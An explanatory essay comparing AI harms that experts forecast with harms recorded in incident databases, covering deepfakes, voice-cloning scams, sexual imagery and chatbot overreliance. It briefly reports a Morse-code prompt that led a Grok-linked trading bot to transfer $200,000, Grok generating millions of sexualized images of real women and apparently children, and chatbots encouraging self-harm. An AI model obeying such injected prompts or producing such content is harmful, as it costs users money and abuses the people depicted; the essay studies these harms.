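# Why the AI harms that occur often differ from the harms experts warned about

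## Threat models, warnings and records of harm

Before the many national elections of 2024, officials and researchers warned that deepfakes would deceive voters. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Political deepfakes did appear and still do. Meanwhile, people were using the same technology to make sexual images of women and girls without their consent, and this became common. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) found dozens of such cases in one database, "far too many to describe individually".

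An anticipated harm is one that a published warning, forecast, risk list or safety policy named before it was common, such as using deepfakes to deceive voters. A realized harm is one that evidence shows has happened to people, whether or not anyone warned of it. Some harms are both. Comparing the two requires knowing what a warning claims, who gave it, and how far to trust the record of what happened next.

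### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause harm, by what route, to whom, and how badly. The term comes from computer security. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for a similar process, risk modelling. The code describes this, in a passage quoted by Hoffmann, as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a systemic risk might come about.

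In one type of telephone fraud with a cloned voice, the actor is a scammer who wants money. The means are a voice-cloning tool and a short recording of a young woman, perhaps from a video she posted. The scammer calls her father, plays him what sounds like his daughter in distress, and demands immediate payment. The father is the victim, and the damage is his fright and any money he sends. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a reported $13,000 scam of this type.

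Listing the steps of a voice-cloning scam in order shows where someone could interrupt it. The maker of the tool could require proof of consent before cloning a voice, or a bank clerk could question the transfer. Listing the steps also commits the modeller to claims that may turn out false, such as that scammers will target parents rather than company accountants.

A threat model can include harms that nobody intends. Hoffmann studied more than 200 recorded incidents, checked the resulting categories against a random sample of 200, and arrived at six routes to harm. In three of them, someone intends the harm: a developer builds a system to cause it, a user misuses a system meant for something else, or an attacker interferes with the system. In the other three, the harm is unintended: the system makes an error, the people supervising it fail to catch one, or the system works as designed in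 a setting where that does damage. Amazon's product search is an example of the last route. An audit found that it ranked products with misinformation about vaccines above accurate ones while promoting popular and relevant goods, as it was designed to do. Security work usually starts from an adversary, and a threat model that starts there can easily leave such cases out.

### Who the experts are

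Experts on AI harm come from several professions that read different literature and worry about different things. Security researchers look for attackers and the weaknesses they could use. AI laboratories write policies about the dangers more capable models might bring. Ethicists have concentrated on discrimination and unfair decisions by institutions. Scholars of abuse study harassment, stalking and sexual violence, including how abusers use new tools. A smaller group studies how people relate to machines; the sociologist Sherry Turkle argued in *Alone Together* (2011) that people were ready to accept machines as companions.

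People tend to warn about harms related to their work. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a running catalogue kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), added several warnings on 26 and 27 November 2026. The AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic warned of catastrophic harm from advanced AI by 2027. The head of Germany's financial regulator warned of a large cyberattack on banks, JP Morgan warned in a report of up to 24 million lost jobs, and the Pope warned of the militarization of AI.

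Published lists of AI risks also tend to reflect the goals and biases of the people who draw them up, according to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared fourteen earlier classifications of AI risks and harms, of which seven addressed the AI community and only one the general public. So when experts are said to have missed a harm, often only one group of them did. A laboratory may well have failed to foresee that users would grow attached to a chatbot, for example, but the attachment would not have surprised Turkle.

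### Five ways a warning can differ from what happens

A warning can be about the wrong kind of harm. Anyone who thought deepfakes mattered only because they might affect elections made this mistake.

A harm that experts warned about can also occur later than they expected, so it can be premature to dismiss a warning because the harm hasn't happened yet. In October 2025 Hoffmann wrote that most attacks on AI systems in the AI Incident Database were experiments that did no real-world damage. By the following summer Atherton had listed a case in which an X user reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to get a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

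The OECD monitor carries a report of more than 2,500 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated political content in Brazil's 2026 elections, including over 1,100 deepfakes. Forecasters had described this kind of harm. But the report does not show that the fakes changed how anyone voted, which is what the more alarming forecasts predicted.

Sometimes experts foresee the act but not the victims. Atherton's list includes purported AI-made nude or pornographic images of school students in Texas, Tasmania and Illinois. Protection planned around candidates and heads of government would have gone to people who already had press offices and lawyers, and none would have gone to schools. Sexual deepfakes therefore differ from the harms in the election warnings in both the type of harm and the people harmed.

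Finally, a warning can be correct and go unheeded. In 2016, Clare Garvie and colleagues at Georgetown University's law school published *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a report on unregulated police use of face recognition. By 2025, Hoffmann had counted at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty face recognition, and Atherton's roundup adds reported cases from Maryland and Florida. Better forecasting would not have helped the people arrested, because those who could have acted on the warning did not, and that failure needs a different remedy.

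### How harms enter the record

Deciding which of these five has occurred requires a record of realized harms, and governments do not yet provide a general one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the legal duties to report AI incidents as of May 2026 and found them narrow and scattered. The EU's rules cover certain high-risk systems and the largest general-purpose models but do not require the reports to be published, and California's rules cover a handful of frontier developers. Most public knowledge therefore comes from incident databases, which are public catalogues of AI harms compiled mostly from news reports. Three of these databases are the most relevant here.

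The AI Incident Database opened in November 2020. Its founders modelled it on aviation, an industry that investigates its accidents and shares the findings. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that the database has no investigators of its own and depends on what the press has already published. Volunteers submit reports, and human editors decide what qualifies. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, but they do not judge whether the allegation is true.

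The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository is older and broader, covering controversies as well as incidents, and ordinary algorithms as well as AI. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an independent public resource, according to the OECD's short catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*.

The OECD's monitor uses software for work that people do in the other two. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter.

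The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. For example, a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian is an incident, while a newly discovered flaw that could make robotaxis hit pedestrians is a hazard.

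The databases differ on what counts as an incident. Suppose a bank employee stops a man from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer. The AI Incident Database counts this near harm as an incident, while under the OECD's wording it looks more like a hazard. Atherton and McGregor's rules normally exclude forecasts, but the OECD's monitor files them as hazards, including the warnings from Jurkovic, the regulator, the bank and the Pope. When Mengesha and colleagues consulted the monitor in 2026, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Comparing past warnings with that combined total would partly mean comparing them with other warnings.

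### Why a count of reports does not measure prevalence

The three catalogues record very different numbers of incidents. A dataset in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) contains 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD's monitor. Differences in method alone could produce gaps this large.

Mengesha and colleagues separate three factors that affect a raw count of harms: how readily people report a harm, how widely they use the system, and how often each use does harm. A rising count may reflect a change in any of them. The researchers' example is conversations in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. The AI Incident Database held two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The OECD's monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but three individual cases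 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general trend stories.

They then used company figures and surveys to estimate the true number of such conversations, and got about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Meanwhile, the number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from roughly 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from about 60 percent to a third, although the number of harmful conversations grew. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and the conclusion that wider use was accompanied by less harm per conversation received only about 59 percent weight in the researchers' own model. But even if the estimate is off by a lot, the true number would still be far above a dozen.

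The same caution applies to deepfakes. Between May and July 2026 the AI Incident Database added 148 records, which Atherton groups by theme. Political and civic influence operations account for 25 and sexual imagery for 12. Fourteen of the 25 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated media around its election and searched the local press for earlier cases. Without that search the two groups would be about equal, so the counts don't show that political fakes are twice as common as sexual ones or that the election warnings were right. Records also vary in size. One of the 12 concerns a New Jersey man who allegedly published hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that non-consensual sexual deepfakes are now so widespread that measuring them requires population surveys and platform data.

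Even aviation, the field the database's founders wanted to imitate, does not count this way. NASA warns that reports to its voluntary flight safety system cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes. Press coverage also favours sudden and dramatic events over slow ones. The databases can still prove that a harm exists, show how it came about, and give a minimum number of cases.

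### Frequency and severity

A count of incidents doesn't show how severe each one was. Atherton's summer list has one record for a name-reading system that reportedly skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony, and one for a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly implicated. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* proposes grading incidents and hazards by severity.

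Frequency is how often a harm occurs, and severity is how much damage it does when it occurs. Suppose a type of fraud reaches 200,000 people a year and costs each of them $500, for a yearly loss of $100 million. Suppose an attack on a power grid has a one percent chance of happening in any given year and would cost $50 billion. Averaged over many years, the attack would cost $500 million a year, five times as much as the fraud. An outcome like this, unlikely in any one year but extremely damaging, is called a tail risk.

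After ten years, the fraud will have had two million victims, and there is about a 90 percent chance that no grid attack will have happened. Someone looking only at the record would conclude that the people who warned about a grid attack had been wrong.

They might have been. If the true chance is one in a thousand, the average cost of the grid attack drops to $50 million a year, half that of the fraud. Ten years without an attack do little to show which figure is right, because such a run is about 90 percent likely if the yearly chance is one in a hundred and 99 percent likely if it is one in a thousand.

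## Comparing forecasts with what was recorded

Few warnings about AI are specific enough to check later. A useful one names the harms, dates from before they became common, and gives some idea of when to expect them. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) came closer to this than most. Its 26 authors worked at universities, policy institutes, a security company and OpenAI, and they drew on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. The report covered only technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or that seemed plausible within five years, so its forecasts ran to about the start of 2023.

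### The scenarios of 2018

Brundage and colleagues described nineteen types of attack, which they sorted into three areas.

| Area | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Digital security | Automated scams tailored to each victim; automated discovery of software flaws; more capable automated hacking; floods of human-like traffic that overwhelm a website; automation of criminals' routine work, such as talking to ransomware victims; use of data to pick the most profitable victims; attacks on the AI inside other software; copying a company's private model by questioning it |
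| Physical security | Terrorist use of commercial drones or self-driving vehicles; tools that give unskilled people skilled abilities, such as self-aiming rifles; one person attacking with many drones; coordinated swarms of robots; attacks by robots far from whoever launched them |
| Political security | State surveillance to suppress dissent; fake video and audio of leaders; disinformation tailored to individual voters; automated searches for influential people to recruit or deceive; floods of false or distracting information; manipulation of what platforms show their users |

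These scenarios include neither sexual imagery nor attachment to chatbots. Chatbots appear only as a tool for scammers, who might use long conversations to win a victim's trust.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* briefly discusses sexual deepfakes, which later became a common harm. Face-swapped pornographic videos began to spread on Reddit in late 2017, while the report was being written. Its chapter on political security treats the realism of some of these videos as an early sign that people might stop believing what they see on video. It also says that Reddit and other sites probably slowed the spread of the face-swapping tool by cracking down on it. The passage does not discuss the people whose faces appeared in the videos.

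The two omissions have different causes. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Making a fake nude of a classmate arguably fits that definition, so Brundage and colleagues could have included it but didn't think to. A user's attachment to a chatbot doesn't fit, because it can develop without anyone intending harm. The paper deliberately excluded unintended harms, indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise when well-meaning parties compete, though it called them "real, important, and urgent". It would therefore be unfair to count the missing chatbots as a failed prediction. But anyone who treated the scenarios as a full list of what to prepare for would have been unprepared for both harms, even though the paper cautioned that "other malicious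 uses will undoubtedly be invented that we do not currently foresee".

Their general reasoning has held up better than their examples. They argued that AI would reduce the human labour an attack requires, so more people could attack, more often, and against victims who had not been worth the effort before. They expected software that imitates voices to create new ways of impersonating people, as it has in the voice-cloning scams on parents. They also thought some people would be more willing to attack if they could stay anonymous and felt less empathy for a distant victim.

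Most of this reasoning could apply to a teenager with an app that makes fake nudes. But the attackers in the report's short stories are an organized crime group in eastern Europe that spreads ransomware and an unknown assassin who hides a bomb in a cleaning robot to kill a finance minister.

### OpenAI's fears about GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a system that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. The company feared misuse, so it at first released the model only in part. In its announcement, OpenAI listed the malicious uses it could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (deceptive messages meant to extract information or money). Like the 2018 report, the announcement allowed for uses the company could not yet anticipate.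 It also listed "more capable dialogue agents", or better chatbots, among the benefits.

Jack Clark revisited the list five years later in *Import AI 375* (2024), an issue of his newsletter. Clark had worked at OpenAI when it announced GPT-2, co-wrote the 2018 report, and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He concluded that everything on the list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that the effects had so far mattered less than the team expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models was probably producing low-grade content to make money online, which the team had not listed. People who do this are responding to the financial incentives of the internet and need not mean any harm.

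Clark traced part of the error to the attacker his team had pictured, an "evil OpenAI" with the same skill and resources as their own organization. Few such organizations exist, and misuse became widespread only when products such as ChatGPT made language models easy for anyone to use. Clark thought fake images had followed the same pattern earlier. He also thought the team had tested too little. It had compared machine-written news articles with real ones, which gave some support to its warning about machine-written news, but it had not tested whether GPT-2 could help someone impersonate others online.

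Clark concluded that people who understand a technology can often tell what others will eventually do with it, but have a poor record of predicting when it will happen, how widely, and how much damage it will do. Errors about timing can do harm because people act on them. Clark suspected that holding GPT-2 back encouraged others to build and release similar models, partly to prove OpenAI wrong. The delay could not have kept the technology scarce for long anyway, since by his rough estimate the cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell from about $50,000 in 2019 to $250 in 2024.

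Clark was reviewing his own team's forecast from memory and general knowledge, without counting cases. He was also arguing against measures such as requiring a licence to develop AI. His account of what the team was thinking is credible because it is first-hand and unflattering. His judgement that the listed misuses had mattered less than expected is weaker because he offered no measure of damage. It also describes the situation in June 2024, and reports of malicious use made up a much larger share of new incidents the following year.

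### What OpenAI found among its own customers

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an interface they could use to build their own products. This let the company see some of what people did with its models. OpenAI described the results in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), whose first author, Miles Brundage, was also the first author of the 2018 report.

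OpenAI designed its rules and detection systems around the dangers that its own and outside research had identified, mainly misleading political content written with GPT-3 and malicious software written with Codex, its model for computer code. It then caught hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including sending spam to promote dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had expected others to be less common.

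One of OpenAI's safeguards failed even though the company had expected the danger. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand. OpenAI reasoned that a language model could automate this work, so it limited how much text GPT-3 would produce at a time. When the company later ran a pilot study of long texts, it found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to think that short posts might be a greater risk than long articles, because people could use them to draw attention to misleading content.

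The mistaken expectations also left OpenAI without a clear policy on some kinds of misuse, so it took longer to deal with them. The company found that published academic tests for language models often didn't match the problems it was seeing. Some left out types of output that it had linked to misuse, such as erotic content. OpenAI built its own software to detect erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm.

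The post gives no breakdown of the hundreds of cases, so it can't show that medical spam was more common than political disinformation. OpenAI could also only count the misuse it detected. In the first years, it reviewed what customers planned to build and kept a waiting list, which may have deterred some propagandists. The post is better evidence of the limits of preparation, because OpenAI had studied misuse for years and still had to rework its defences after seeing what people did.

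### Comparing developers, researchers and incidents

Clark and OpenAI each looked back at one organization's expectations. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) covers whole professions, comparing the risks developers mention, the risks researchers mention, and the harms that appear in the AI Incident Database.

To see which risks developers described, the researchers collected nearly 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. A model card describes a model, its intended uses and its limits. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85 percent of those sections held no real information, mostly because the developer had left in the template's placeholder text. The other 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks.

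Rao and colleagues took the researchers' risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which then listed 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. For realized harms, they used the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories. They kept the labels that people had assigned to the repository's own risks.

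| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content, plus system failures and limitations | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

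The top row combines two categories, and its figure for researchers is what remains after subtracting the other five. Discrimination and toxic content make up 44 percent of developers' mentions and 27 percent of incidents. System failures and limitations make up 37 percent of mentions and 24 percent of incidents. Developers write mostly about problems they can find by testing a model, such as errors on long texts or worse results for some groups of people. These concerns are relevant, since the two categories cover about half of all recorded incidents. But developers rarely describe what someone with bad intentions could do with a model that works well.

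Malicious use accounts for 4 percent of the risks developers mention and 22 percent of incidents. Developers often copy risk sections from one another, and the comparison counts every copy, but the share of mentions is also 4 percent in the catalogue without duplicates. In 2022 the share was about 1 percent.

Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers, too, overlook malicious use. The evidence for this is weaker, because the gap is only five percentage points and people labelled one side of the comparison while GPT-4o labelled the other. In the team's test on the repository, GPT-4o matched the human labels 83 percent of the time. It also classified 32 risks, about 3 percent of the repository, as malicious use when people had put them in other categories. The difference in labelling could therefore explain up to three of the five points.

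Some of the clearer differences are within the seven categories and don't show in the category totals. In privacy and security, attacks on AI systems and leaks of personal information each made up 6 percent of all the risks researchers identified, but leaks made up 7 percent of incidents and attacks only 1 percent. In malicious use, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 15 percent of all incidents, while disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence together accounted for 7 percent.

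### Why a share of mentions is not a probability

The table's 7 percent for overreliance means that about 68 of the 967 entries in the repository concern overreliance or the loss of human agency. No researcher predicted that overreliance would cause 7 percent of all harm, so the table can't be used to judge researchers' forecasts. People who compile lists of risks usually enter each risk once, whether it is a daily nuisance or a remote catastrophe. A risk gets more entries when more authors write about it or when they split it into more specific risks, and neither makes it more likely to happen.

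The incident figures count events that reached the press and then the database. Two percent of 869 is about 17 such events. The 68 entries are ideas, so the two counts have different units.

A harm's share of recorded incidents also depends on how many incidents of other kinds are recorded. Suppose a database gains 100 incidents in a year, of which 20 are scams and 2 involve overreliance. The next year scams rise to 100, overreliance rises to 4, and everything else stays the same. The total is now 182, so overreliance has gone from 2 percent of incidents to only 2.2 percent, even though the number of cases doubled.

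Successful warnings also distort the comparison. If researchers write a lot about a danger and companies prevent it as a result, the danger will account for a large share of the warnings but a small share of the incidents, just as a false alarm would.

The table is still useful despite these objections. A difference as large as 4 percent against 22 percent is a good reason to ask what developers are leaving out, but answering that question requires looking at the cases themselves.

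### Overreliance and the slowness of the record

Early comparisons can be misleading, as the figures for overreliance show. In January 2025, researchers seemed to give overreliance more than three times as much attention as the record justified. Rao and colleagues regarded this concern as forward-looking rather than excessive, because harms from overreliance take longer to appear, are harder to trace to a cause, and make the news less often.

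The AI Incident Database collects discrete events, so it can miss harm that builds gradually. A man who relies on a chatbot more each month and sees less of his friends may come to serious harm without any single event that a journalist could report. His case may enter the database only if it ends in a death, an arrest or a lawsuit.

A rise in reports in this category would suggest that the record was slow to reflect these harms, rather than that the researchers had raised a false alarm. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* allows a rough check, because it uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database into the same seven categories. TIME reported that, in the tracker's data, incidents in this category rose in 2025, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell. The rise included cases of what the press calls "ChatGPT psychosis", in which people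 develop delusions during long conversations with a chatbot. The increase that Mengesha and colleagues found in records of chatbots failing users with suicidal thoughts also suggests that the record was slow.

This supports the idea that the harms were recorded late, but it doesn't settle the matter. Chatbots gained many users over the same period, and journalists became more interested in such stories after the first ones appeared. Some of the harm may also have been new in 2025, in which case the low figure in January was accurate at the time and the researchers were early. The warning was not a false alarm under any of these explanations.

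### What incidents with generative AI involved

The 869 incidents that Rao and colleagues studied involve warehouse robots and search engines as well as chatbots and deepfakes. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers only generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. The researchers combined the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault.

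Two of the researchers then labelled the incidents by hand. They practised together on a random tenth of them, labelled the rest separately, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. For each incident they recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. An incident can therefore count towards two harms.

The following table gives 11 of the 41 harms they found. The last column shows whether the 2018 scenarios or OpenAI's list for GPT-2 included something similar.

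| Harm | Incidents | Named in 2018 or 2019? |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation or identity theft | 108 | Yes |
| Political manipulation or interference | 95 | Yes |
| Loss of copyright or similar rights | 69 | No |
| Spread of false beliefs | 68 | Yes, as deliberate deception |
| Loss of money or earnings | 52 | Yes, through scams |
| Toxic content | 48 | Yes, as deliberate abuse |
| Sexualization | 46 | No |
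| Overburdening of places meant for human work | 26 | Only as a deliberate attack |
| Cyberattacks | 11 | Yes |
| Overreliance | 1 | No |
| Addiction | 1 | No |

On this evidence, the early forecasters did fairly well. They named the two most frequent harms and were right to worry about attackers, since malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents (40 percent), more than any other failure. Most incidents hurt people who were not using the system, such as the subject of a deepfake. However, in *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024), Velázquez and colleagues found that most of the harm in 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds was unintended and usually fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative AI and older systems.

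The harms that the forecasters missed often involve no attacker. Many of the copyright cases arose because AI companies had collected other people's work to train their models. Li and colleagues also describe the overburdening of places meant for work made by people, a harm they had not found in any earlier classification they reviewed. Their example is a group of magazines that stopped accepting online submissions because they received so many poor AI-written stories. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues imagined bots flooding information channels on purpose. The people who swamped the magazines presumably just wanted to be published, which fits Clark's point about low-grade content and money.

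The table has about twice as many incidents of political manipulation as of sexualization, which counts against the view that the election warnings were misplaced. Part of the difference comes from the coding rules. When an incident involved more than two harms, the researchers kept the two most severe. They judged severity partly by how many people were affected, so they were more likely to keep harms to society than harms to one person.

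When a report didn't make clear whether any harm had occurred, the researchers assumed the worst. In one case a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they coded it as if the decision had been a mistake. Under the same rule, a fake video of a candidate can count as political manipulation even if it changed nobody's vote. The 95 political incidents are therefore best understood as attempts, some of which may have had no effect. A sexual deepfake needs no such assumption, because it harms the person shown whether or not viewers believe it is real. The researchers warn that the press may report deepfake impersonations more readily than other harms.

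The single incidents of overreliance and addiction are weak evidence of how common these harms are, since gradual harms seldom get into either database. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues also wrote that such harms may fall mainly on the users of generative AI. If so, a record that captured more of these harms could weaken their finding that users bear little of the harm.

### Incident shares since 2025

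Newer figures show a further shift towards deliberate harm. In one version of its tracker, the MIT AI Risk Repository attributed 35 percent of all incidents to malicious actors, and 57 percent of those reported in 2025. System failures came second, at 22 percent of all incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 malicious incidents. The tracker has since grown to 1,600 incidents, and malicious actors remain the largest category. About half of all incidents are intentional, and deepfake video generators are the most common type of system involved.

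The year in these figures is the year of the report, which can differ from the year of the event. Atherton gives the same caution about the 109 records that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) shows that the labels are also uncertain. Two experts independently classified ten incidents and then agreed on an answer for each. When choosing among the seven categories, most of the language models matched the agreed answers about as often as the experts had matched each other. But with ten incidents, changing one label moves the score by ten percentage points. Labelling errors could easily explain a difference of a few points, but probably not a rise to 57 percent in one year.

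Brundage and colleagues expected attempts at misuse to increase as AI spread, and recorded malicious incidents have grown. How well their forecast matches the record depends on how finely incidents are classified. None of the seven categories is specific to sexual imagery, so a fake nude of a student and a fake speech by a president may both be filed under malicious use. Both would then appear to confirm the forecast, although only the speech was among its scenarios.

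Cyberattacks, by contrast, may be undercounted. Eight of the nineteen scenarios concerned digital security, and Brundage and colleagues cited a survey in which 62 percent of respondents at a security conference expected attackers to use AI within a year. Yet very few of the recent malicious incidents in the tracker's data up to 2025 are cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues had already noted that after a successful attack, it can be hard to tell whether AI, a person or simple automation did the work. A deepfake is usually evidence that someone used AI to make it, but a deceptive email that gets an employee to reveal a password may leave no sign of who or what wrote it.

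## Demand: why deepfakes produced more sexual abuse than election fraud

Sexual abuse was both the first harm from deepfakes and the most common. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted face-swapped videos, most of which put celebrities into pornography without their consent. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) traces both the word and the technique to these posts. The user relied on an autoencoder, a program that learns to compress pictures of a face and then rebuild them. If one compressor learns from two people's faces, and each face has its own rebuilder, the program can rebuild the first person's expression with the second person's face. An ordinary home computer could do this, so by 2018 forecasters could already see what people were using it for.

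They could also see that the victims would include people other than film stars. In April 2018 a pornographic deepfake of the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub spread through social media and messaging apps. She later wrote that it had made her more cautious about what she said online.

In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), Henry Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, a Dutch company that sold deepfake-detection software, reported finding 14,678 deepfake videos online, of which 96 percent were non-consensual pornography. The people in the pornographic videos were all women, mostly actresses and singers. Deeptrace could count only what it found on public sites, and websites that collect and label sexual deepfakes are easier to count than scattered political clips. But the pornographic share would fall to half only if Deeptrace had missed more than 13,000 non-pornographic videos.

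### How public warnings moved to elections

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron did much to shape the policy debate with *Deep Fakes*, a 2019 article in the California Law Review. They discussed sexual exploitation in it and expected most of the victims to be women. Raza says the article presented deepfakes as threats to privacy, democracy and national security, and illustrated them with scenarios about public figures, but this is closer to what many readers took from the article than to what it contained. Citron had already written a book about the online abuse of women, and she continued to warn about sexual deepfakes, as did campaigners against the sharing of intimate images and charities that protect children.

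Lawmakers addressed sexual deepfakes early. In October 2019, California adopted two deepfake laws together. One let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, and the other restricted deceptive videos of candidates in the 60 days before an election.

By 2024, however, elections dominated the public warnings. In January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. The ranking covered all false information, but the Forum stressed that AI was making the problem worse, and news coverage often connected the two. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan quote the Forum's warning as typical of the time. They had predicted the opposite, because AI makes false content easier to produce but no easier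 to distribute.

Election deepfakes may have attracted more attention partly because elections have a set date and because the politicians who hold hearings on deepfakes can easily imagine appearing in one. Most research on detecting deepfakes also continued to focus on videos of public figures. The people warning about sexual abuse had better evidence because they were describing harm that was already happening.

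### How common sexual deepfakes have become

Synthetic sexual imagery here means AI-made sexual images of real people without their consent and AI-made sexual images of children. No single source measures all of it, and the available figures are counts of different things, including files, schools, victims and requests to a chatbot.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and helps remove child sexual abuse material, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to figures Raza cites. Its analysts examine material that they find or the public reports, and judge whether it is illegal under British law. The figures therefore depend on where the analysts look, and a single busy forum could add hundreds of videos. More searching could explain a doubling, but probably not most of a 260-fold rise in one year.

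Raza lists these videos under sexual images made by victims' peers, but the figures don't fully support that. The figures do not separate a teenager's fake of a classmate from material that adult offenders make for one another, and some of the videos may not show any identifiable child. They are good evidence that people are making more AI videos of child abuse, but they don't measure how much of this happens among pupils.

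Better evidence about pupils comes from South Korea. In August 2024 it emerged that people were sharing sexual deepfakes of students and teachers in group chats on Telegram. Raza describes more than 500 affected schools and thousands of victims, and notes that over 80 percent of the suspects the authorities identified were minors. Teenagers who share images with people they know may be easier to identify than strangers, so minors' true share of offenders could be lower. Still, the cases show that many of the people making these images were not professional criminals or especially skilled.

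Surveys can reach victims who never told the police or a reporter. The American child-protection organization Thorn asked 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 about sexual deepfakes for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one in eight knew someone who had been targeted, and about one in seventeen said they had been targeted themselves. Two percent admitted to making such images.

These answers are self-reported, so the true rate could be lower or higher. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question, and some victims don't know that an image exists. But more than 30 million people in the United States are in this age group, so one in seventeen would be close to two million. Even if the survey overstated the problem tenfold, there would be nearly 200,000 victims in one country and one age group, compared with the dozens of cases that Hoffmann found in the AI Incident Database.

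An episode in early 2026 showed how many people would use such a tool if it were readily available. Around the New Year, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would edit a photograph of a woman to put her in a bikini or less, and would post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted over eleven days and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in that time, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

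Both figures include some images that harmed nobody, because the researchers generally couldn't tell whether a picture showed a real person or whether that person had agreed to it. For example, they would include a bikini picture that a woman requested of herself. The company first limited image generation to paying users and then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then the requests had shown that demand for such images extended well beyond the specialist websites Deeptrace had studied.

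### Laws against sexual deepfakes

Governments have responded by penalizing different people. South Korea's parliament targeted demand in September 2024, when it voted for prison terms of up to three years for people who knowingly possess or watch sexual deepfakes. The United States made it a federal crime in May 2025 to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request.

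The European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to a European Commission announcement that month. Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act through an amendment that came into force in July 2026.

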